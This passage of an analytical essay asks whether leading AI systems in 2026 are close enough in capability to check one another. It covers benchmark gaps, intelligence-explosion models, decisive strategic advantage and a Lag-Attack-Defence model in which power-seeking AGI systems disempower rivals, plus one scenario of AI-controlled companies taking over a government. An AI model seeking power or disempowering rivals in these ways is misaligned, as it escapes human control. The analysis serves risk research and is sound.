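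The 500-step example doesn't fully answer the scaling laws, because raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent requires ten times fewer mistakes, and no scaling law predicts that from ten times the compute. If mistakes fell by only 11 per cent, as the loss does in Kaplan's formula, the chance of completing the task would rise from about 0.7 per cent to about 1.1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that every mistake is fatal. If a system is 99 per cent reliable but notices and repairs nine in every ten of its mistakes, its reliability rises to 99.9 per cent. A weaker system could therefore catch up with a stronger one by using more compute to check its work, at least where it can recognise its own mistakes.

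A modest gap in ability can lead to a very large gap in results, but a system with more compute may not be even modestly more able. Compute alone is therefore a poor guide to how unequal two systems are, and direct tests on long tasks are a better one.

### Laboratories, factories and chips

Even a system that thinks much better or faster than its rivals has to wait for physical processes. Trammell imagines a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could manage it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody would have to build it first. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced less than the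 digital parts by 2030, though it adds that companies will have strong incentives to remove the delays.

AI research also has physical limits. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. More compute also takes time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to construct. Larger projects may take longer, and one projection in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in the stock of compute adds a year of waiting.

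These delays can help preserve a balance. A leader that has to build factories before it can use a new weapon gives its rivals time to notice and respond. But the same delays hold back a follower that is short of chips, because it may have to wait years for a new data centre however good its researchers are. It can rent capacity in the meantime, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, but only if the owner agrees. Some bids for power may also need no new factories, because a system that attacked its rivals through computer networks could use machines that already exist.

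## How far apart are the leading AI systems now?

Computing power is a poor guide to how unequal two AI systems are, so researchers compare them with tests. A single test rarely stays useful for long, because it starts out too hard for every model and may be too easy for the best ones a year or two later. Tracking the gap between developers over time therefore requires combining many tests.

### How researchers measure the distance

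The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 tests into one score per model. It borrows its statistics from education, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*. Tests also differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, which we can call *s*. The expected score of a model on a test is then

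1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability (*C*) equals the test's difficulty (*D*) should score 50 per cent. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the results at once, and uses each model's *C* as its score on the index.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Because the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, a gap of 7 points represents about six months of recent progress.

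METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR estimates a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly double the horizon. If that still holds, a model 10 points behind has a horizon about a quarter as long. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached, so the horizon is of little use for comparing the leaders.

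Lag measures the gap in calendar time, but it leaves out what the leader has gained since it first reached the follower's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a different index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51, matching a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

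### How often the lead changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 more leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. Half of them lost the lead within about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 kept it longest, for 98 days.

Some of these changes are small, because Epoch counts any increase in the best score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. The new leader may also come from the same developer as the old one. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. OpenAI also led for seven months in 2025, from April to November, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in succession, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Globaia, which has charted Epoch's data by developer, counts 12 occasions since GPT-4 on which the record passed from one laboratory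 to another. Developers still overtake one another often, but they hold the lead for months rather than the weeks that a single model does.

### The spread at one date

Epoch's data for the same analysis also show how far apart the developers were in the summer of 2026. The last column converts each gap into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model on the index | Released | Score | Points behind | Months |
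|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
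| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level. Google and Meta trailed them by about half a year, and xAI, a well-funded American company, was also behind four Chinese developers. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, OpenAI's model could handle tasks five to six times as long as xAI's could.

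A snapshot like this partly reflects who released a model most recently. Google's entry was already four months old, and Google had led in November 2025. Epoch's estimates also have wide margins of error, from 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and from 153 to 163 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The two leading developers stayed close through the autumn. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its indexes of general ability and programming. In November, the two best models on Epoch's index again came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the September results, however, Astra did the tasks on the general index for about 40 per cent of what Fable 5.1 cost, so a customer with a fixed budget could buy about two and a half times as much work of the same standard. Indexes of ability do not measure that difference, although a cheaper system can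 be run in many more copies.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. How far these models trail closed ones matters for the balancing argument because people outside a few large companies would depend on open-weight models in a contest between AI systems.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson at Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the leading closed model on each day from January to late May 2026. For each day, they found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three in a study of the years up to October 2025. Their test favours the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5 per cent of the simulations they ran to allow for error. When they required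 the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in ability was 8 points.

In computer security the lag seems longer, and estimates vary. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 trailed the closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Both Claude models came out before April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever observed. The lag in months therefore understates how much better the leading models were by July. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight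 model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. It put the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture. A model that far behind can still do serious damage. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

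The gap between Chinese and American developers is nearly the same as the gap between open and closed models, because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is not open-weight, matched the score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had achieved six months earlier, a lag close to the average.

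### Sudden separations

On some tests, one system has suddenly moved far ahead of the others. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score in July 2026, about 30 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored about 63 per cent under the same conditions.

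The formula behind the Epoch index suggests how this can happen without a great leap in general ability. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.5. A model with a capability of 158 should score 27 per cent and a model with 162 should score 73 per cent, although they are only three or four months of progress apart. On a test of the same difficulty with a steepness of 0.1, the same two models would score 45 and 55 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 may simply be a steep test. The two scores also do not measure the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on any one day, because by September Anthropic had released a newer model, the one that tied with Astra on the broader indices.

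In a second case, from mathematics, Epoch ran leading models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. One model solved two problems and the others solved none. Two successes are too few to rank the models. If four equally able models solved two problems in total, and chance decided which model solved each, one model would solve both a quarter of the time.

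Even so, two systems with the same average score on a broad index can differ in ways that matter. If the outcome of a struggle between them depended on finding one flaw in the other's defences, the system that found it would win.

### Why public scores can mislead

Epoch AI can score only models that enough people have tested, and it notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Its data list AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, without a score. If a leader keeps each new model to itself for four months and a follower releases its own at once, a follower that appears to be four months behind is actually eight months behind. If both hold their models back equally long, the apparent lag is about right, but outsiders cannot check which is the case.

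Developers also release restricted versions of their models. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so tests of that version may not show what OpenAI and its approved customers can do with the same model.

Tests that have become too easy also hide gaps. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so even a far better rival could score only two percentage points higher.

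Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra's 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 comes from a harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses for every developer's models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent in another harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage which information stays available to the model. Changing the harness added 37 percentage points, more than the 32 that separated Astra from Claude Opus 5. Testing models in a common harness may understate what a model can do with its developer's best software, but when the harnesses differ, part of the gap in scores may be due to the software rather than the models.

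Scores can exaggerate a gap when one developer tunes its model to a test more than its rivals do, which raises the model's score without making it better at other work. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results, which is why Epoch AI runs many tests itself. A trailing open-weight model can also look worse than it is if testers use it through an outside hosting company that runs it badly.

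However, the evidence suggests that tuning makes followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Open-weight models tend to fall further behind closed ones on private tests, which their developers cannot prepare for, than on public ones. So four months is more likely to be an underestimate of the lag than an overestimate.

### Who has the computing power

Among the five leading developers at the end of 2025, the one with the most computing power had 2.8 times as much as the one with the least. This gap can change quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, a developer that started with half of OpenAI's spending and grew as fast as Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about two and a half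 years. The growing supply of chips could also change the ranking. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips equivalent to about two million Nvidia H100s, more than the equivalent of 1.74 million that OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

The gap between the United States and China is much wider, if single sites are a fair guide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a seventh as much training compute as GPT-5. DeepSeek's model came out eight months later and has almost the same score. Grok 4, from xAI, may have taken more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, but it scored 3 points lower. Epoch marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but they fit the view that more compute may bring little by itself. China's shortage of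 chips has so far delayed its developers by months rather than years.

### Are they equal enough?

Whether the leading systems are close enough to check one another depends on the version of the balancing argument. Brin wants competitors of relatively equal strength, and in 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly met that standard. The Foresight Institute's chapter requires only that the rest together far outweigh the leader. At the end of 2025, the next four developers after OpenAI each had at least 0.62 million H100-equivalents of computing power, so together they had at least about 2.5 million, against OpenAI's 1.74 million. It is doubtful that this lead is large enough, and it matters only if all four would act together. Wenger's deterrence requires the least equality, and the attacks on Firefox suggest that a developer half a year behind could still hurt a leader.

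These figures can't show whether the leading systems will stay close. They cover systems that are not yet AGI, over a few years in which the best score rose at a steady rate. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a growing gap in ability. The closeness may also depend on leaders releasing their best models. Followers can study those models and train their own on the output, a practice called distillation. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, its rivals would lose that help, and the public indices would no longer show how far ahead it was.

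## Could a small lead grow into a very large one?

In 2026 the leading developers were months apart, and how much a few months matter depends on how fast the systems improve. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead of a follower by a factor of

2^(lag / doubling time).

A leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If it doubled every week, the leader would be more than 100,000 times as capable.

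These numbers depend on the choice of scale. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The formula suits quantities that double, such as METR's time horizon. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals about 5 points, and would equal about 23 if progress became five times as fast. On either scale, a constant lag produces a widening gap only if progress speeds up.

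### The intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting progress to speed up is that AI systems will take over AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

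"Unquestionably" was too strong. Each new design might be harder to improve than the last, and the difficulty might grow faster than the designer's ability. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the contest between the two as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a company doubles its research staff but the remaining ideas are twice as hard to find, it improves its system no faster than before. While people do the research, optimisation power grows only as fast as developers can hire and fund them. Once the system supplies most of the effort, every improvement adds to the optimisation power behind the next one.

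Bostrom thought the speed of this process would largely determine how many projects went through it at the same time. If it took hours or days, one project would probably finish before a second had begun. If it took decades, many projects would be under way at once. If it took some time in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

How far a lead grows also depends on what the AI systems improve. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish an explosion in software alone, one that also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that also includes chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, since a developer can carry it out in its own data centres. A full-stack explosion needs many industries in many countries, so the gains would be shared more widely.

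### Two developers three months apart

A software explosion is also the easiest kind to calculate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI systems doing all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then lets the same chips do more research.

Let *r* be the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But after each doubling the chips also supply effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

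2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they get longer.

Suppose two identical developers start three months apart. Each needs three months for its first doubling, so the leader's software is twice as good when the follower starts. The table shows the gap when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

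| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Months until the leader's tenth doubling | Leader's software relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 74 | 1.15 times |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 | 6 times |

A modest difference in *r* determines whether the same head start grows or fades. At *r* = 1.2, the leader's tenth doubling takes only about a month, so by then a three-month lag covers more than two and a half doublings. At *r* = 0.8, the tenth doubling takes more than 14 months, so the same lag covers only a small part of it.

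The example assumes that *r* stays constant, that adding researchers never leads to duplicated work, that neither developer has to wait for a training run to finish, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. It also assumes equal hardware, and a difference in hardware would matter more than the head start. If both developers started on the same day with the same software, but the follower had half as many chips, the follower's first doubling would take six months. By the leader's tenth doubling, the leader's software would be about 80 times as good as the follower's at *r* = 1.2, and about 8 times as good at *r* = 0.8. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had more than twice as many chips as SpaceXAI.

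*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions this kind of compounding as one reason the United States might acquire powerful AI well before other countries. The United States already has several advantages in AI development, and a small initial lead could grow into a much larger one.

Taken literally, the model has an absurd implication at *r* = 1.2, where doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 27 months. Ord traces this to neglect of the generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. Software can become infinitely good in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. A system can redesign the software around a model in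 seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

He thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate until the generation time reached its minimum, continue for a while at a fast but steady rate, and then level off as the systems approached some limit. Such a minimum would also limit the gap. If every doubling took at least a month, a follower three months behind could never trail by more than a factor of eight. Once the leader levelled off, an identical follower would catch up within three months, unless the leader had used that time to stop it.

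Forethought gives less weight to the delay from training new models. Training one may take months today, but more efficient methods have already reduced the resources needed for training runs and experiments, and AI researchers could keep shortening both. Forethought concludes that the first systems to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

### What is the value of *r*?

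Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" from the researcher Ajeya Cotra for the two sides of the line. In a foom, a percentage improvement in software leads to a larger percentage increase in what the AI researchers produce next, while in a fizzle it leads to a smaller one.

Forethought finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put *r* above 1. In a companion study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

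*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts *r* at almost exactly 1, dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, which means efficiency triples. Staff and the chips used for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

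The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency is estimated to rise. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, including a tenfold rise each year. If research effort still triples, *r* is then ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Another estimate, for the largest models, is a 2.5-fold rise each year, which gives an *r* of about 0.8. A head start would grow under the first estimate and fade under the second.

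All of these estimates also come from years in which developers kept adding chips. If software improved partly because developers had more chips to experiment on, *r* on fixed hardware would be lower than the historical estimates.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether the gains would be concentrated in a single project, allowing it to pull away from everyone else.

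Yudkowsky expected that a small lead might grow into a very large one. He thought general intelligence rested on a small number of deep insights, which one team could find first. A system that could rewrite its own design would then improve the intelligence it used to make further improvements, which he thought no company or country had ever been able to do. He also doubted that rival AI systems would become equally capable through trade, because a piece of one mind might be useless in a mind with a different design. He cited humans as a precedent, since they came to dominate the planet after fairly modest changes to a primate brain.

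Hanson thought this left out where most ability comes from. In his view, a capable mind needs an enormous stock of knowledge and tools, and economies build up such stocks through many small innovations in many places, so a project that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind those that bought, sold and copied. He also pointed to earlier jumps in economic growth, when farming and industry each made some groups much richer than others but knowledge leaked to others. Britain, for example, industrialised first, and its neighbours soon copied it.

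Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could overtake a large stock of human knowledge very quickly. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that their dispute was about systems able to do nearly everything.

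The language models that followed partly support both views. Much of the progress since 2017 builds on one general design, the Transformer, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the models learned from a vast amount of human writing, they are very expensive to train, and several companies have taken turns in the lead, all of which fits Hanson's view better. This doesn't settle the dispute, because people were still directing the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when they no longer do.

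### How followers catch up

Real developers learn from each other all the time, unlike the two in the *r* model. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Developers who are behind also use distillation to learn from better models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) accepts that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage, but also cites analysts who believe that espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.

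Leaks limit a follower's lag in time more reliably than they limit the gap in capability. If a follower obtains everything the leader knows after two months, it can never be more than two months behind. With a two-month lag, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, 4 times as capable if it doubles every month, and several hundred times as capable if it doubles every week. For a balance to survive an intelligence explosion, ideas would have to leak faster as progress sped up.

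Rivals would probably learn less from the leader through some channels. If AI systems did most of the research, few employees would understand it in detail, so those who moved to a rival would take less knowledge with them. Distillation would also help rivals less if the leader kept its best model to itself. Theft, by contrast, would become more rewarding, because a stolen model that can do AI research could do the work of a research staff, though the thief would still need the chips to run it.

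Hardware can hold the leader back too. Some better methods pay off fully only in very large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the compute used for training:

C = min(A, T) · T.

Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips. Two developers with the same number of chips would therefore eventually reach the same capability, even if one had better algorithms. A developer with twice as many chips could reach four times that capability.

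A leader may therefore need to use its better models to get more chips. The simplest way is to sell the models' services and buy chips with the proceeds. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates within AI companies, although investors still fund most of the companies' spending. A trailing developer can therefore keep pace with the leader in chips for as long as investors believe it will catch up.

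### Evidence from 2026

We can partly measure how close AI research is to speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if developers added no more staff or chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *r* is 1, that 4.5-point gain must double research effort for efficiency to double again in the same time. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

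Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point a model scores has recently added about 9 per cent to productivity. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026 Anthropic's models scored 16 points higher, and its staff reported that they were four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold.

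The margin is less secure than it looks, because the 15 per cent threshold depends on *r*. If software efficiency really rises tenfold a year and *r* is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and a fourfold gain in productivity would cross it. But developers have begun to use far more compute to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher.

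Cunningham and colleagues also expect each extra point to become more valuable as AI systems take on more of the work, and Anthropic's measurements show that this shift can happen quickly. In a comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. On Anthropic's index of research automation, Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company had not yet found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, even with Claude leading about a quarter of the work.

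One explanation is that people still do the parts of the work that set the pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers another, comparing research to an orchard. Each new generation of AI systems picks the improvements within its reach, so progress jumps once and then returns to its old rate until a better generation arrives. A leader would then pull ahead for a while after each new model, and its rivals would make the same jump when they reached that level. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, if a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, no researcher can more than double its efficiency.

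AI systems may also improve quickly at tasks with answers a computer can check, such as speeding up a program, and much less at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would still affect the balance among AI systems if the tasks included finding security flaws.

Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters estimated the chance that the growth of effective compute, which counts both chips and better software, would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In September 2026, 22 researchers wrote that,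 according to some tentative extrapolations, AI systems could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Rivals may not get much warning if AI self-improvement starts to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats AI research like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that measures whether an improvement in one generation leads to a larger or smaller one in the next. Improvements compound when the number is above 1. It can pass 1 at any level of capability, and before anyone sees progress accelerate, but progress can also be fast while the number is below 1. The change would show up in measures such as how long each development cycle takes and how much of each improvement carries over to the next system, but developers hold most of this information.

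## How large a lead would let one system overpower the rest?

A system that pulls ahead endangers its rivals only if it can turn its lead into power over them. Bostrom called a lead large enough to do this a decisive strategic advantage. A system could have this advantage without using it, because it might be too cautious or too scrupulous to act. The term also doesn't specify how many months ahead a system would have to be.

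### Bostrom's case

In an example from Bostrom that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, a project needs a year to take its AI system from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months the system reaches the crossover, the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three months later it is strongly superintelligent. A rival six months behind reaches the crossover in month 15, when the leader has already been strongly superintelligent for three months. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In the summer of 2026, Google and Meta trailed the leaders by roughly six months.

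*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a leading system that cripples its rivals while they are only slightly behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a slower route, in which the leader interferes with its adversaries' AI development and builds an economic, then industrial, then military advantage. Crippling a few data centres might take days, but outbuilding a rival's industry would take much longer and so require a lasting lead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes assessing any such route by the materials it needs, how long someone must control the system to complete it, and how others could counter it. For example, a cyberweapon requires only a computer, whereas a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

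It looks hard for a small group to overpower the rest by economic means alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace. If the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would have only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant, Diego Caleiro, objected that the team could steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob them. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

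### Could a slower rise be enough?

Kaj Sotala argued in 2018 that an AI system may not need to reach Bostrom's threshold to be dangerous. He defined a "major strategic advantage" as enough power to cause a catastrophe for human society, which is less than the power needed to rule it. A system might also gain influence gradually, because competition gives businesses and armies a reason to hand more control to AI.

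In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast, with many projects advancing together. He still gave a chance of 30 per cent or more that one project would become able to dominate the world. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If 30 years of progress took between four months and three years, a lead of that length would be enough for one project to dominate.

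The historical claim is less secure than the naval example suggests, because winning battles against outdated armies is easier than governing every country afterwards. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a project is three years ahead when progress becomes ten times as fast. To remain three years ahead, it must be ahead by what used to be 30 years of progress, so its stock of secret ideas has to grow tenfold. This happens automatically if every project makes its own discoveries and keeps them secret. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They remain three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, its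 rivals get those ideas too, so its stock of secret ideas grows only slightly and its lead in years shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He pictures such a company, probably already controlled by its own AI systems, taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than fighting it. Comparing military strength would therefore be a poor way to assess that danger.

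### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn the question into a comparison of durations. They imagine two power-seeking AGI systems, one of which starts developing before the other. Their model has four quantities:

- Takeoff time (*TT*) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
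- Lag time (*LT*) is the time between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (*AT*) is how long a system needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*DT*) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first system's takeoff, that system can attack after *TT* + *AT*. The second has its defence ready after *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The first system therefore prevails if

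TT + AT < LT + TT + DT,

which simplifies to

AT < LT + DT.

The length of takeoff doesn't affect how large a lead is needed, because it is the same for both systems. Whether it lasts a week or ten years, it delays the attack and the defence equally.

Nobody knows the other three durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as a normal distribution (a bell curve). They give two numerical cases, shown here as mean ± standard deviation. The unit could be days.

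| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the first system prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

In the second case, the attack takes on average 12 days longer than the lag and the defence together. The standard deviation of that difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the attacker is very unlikely to succeed. If the lag were 27 days instead of 15, the attacker's chance of success would be 0.5, and at 39 days it would be 0.997. A lead of a month can be harmless or decisive, depending on how long an attack takes.

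The model can also be used with much vaguer beliefs. The first system is certain to prevail if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that someone expects a lag of months, an attack time of days, and a defence time about half as long as the attack time. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

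| Ordering | Probability | Does the first system prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| LT > AT > DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT > DT > AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT > AT > LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT > LT > AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT > LT > DT | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| AT > DT > LT | 0.04 | Perhaps |

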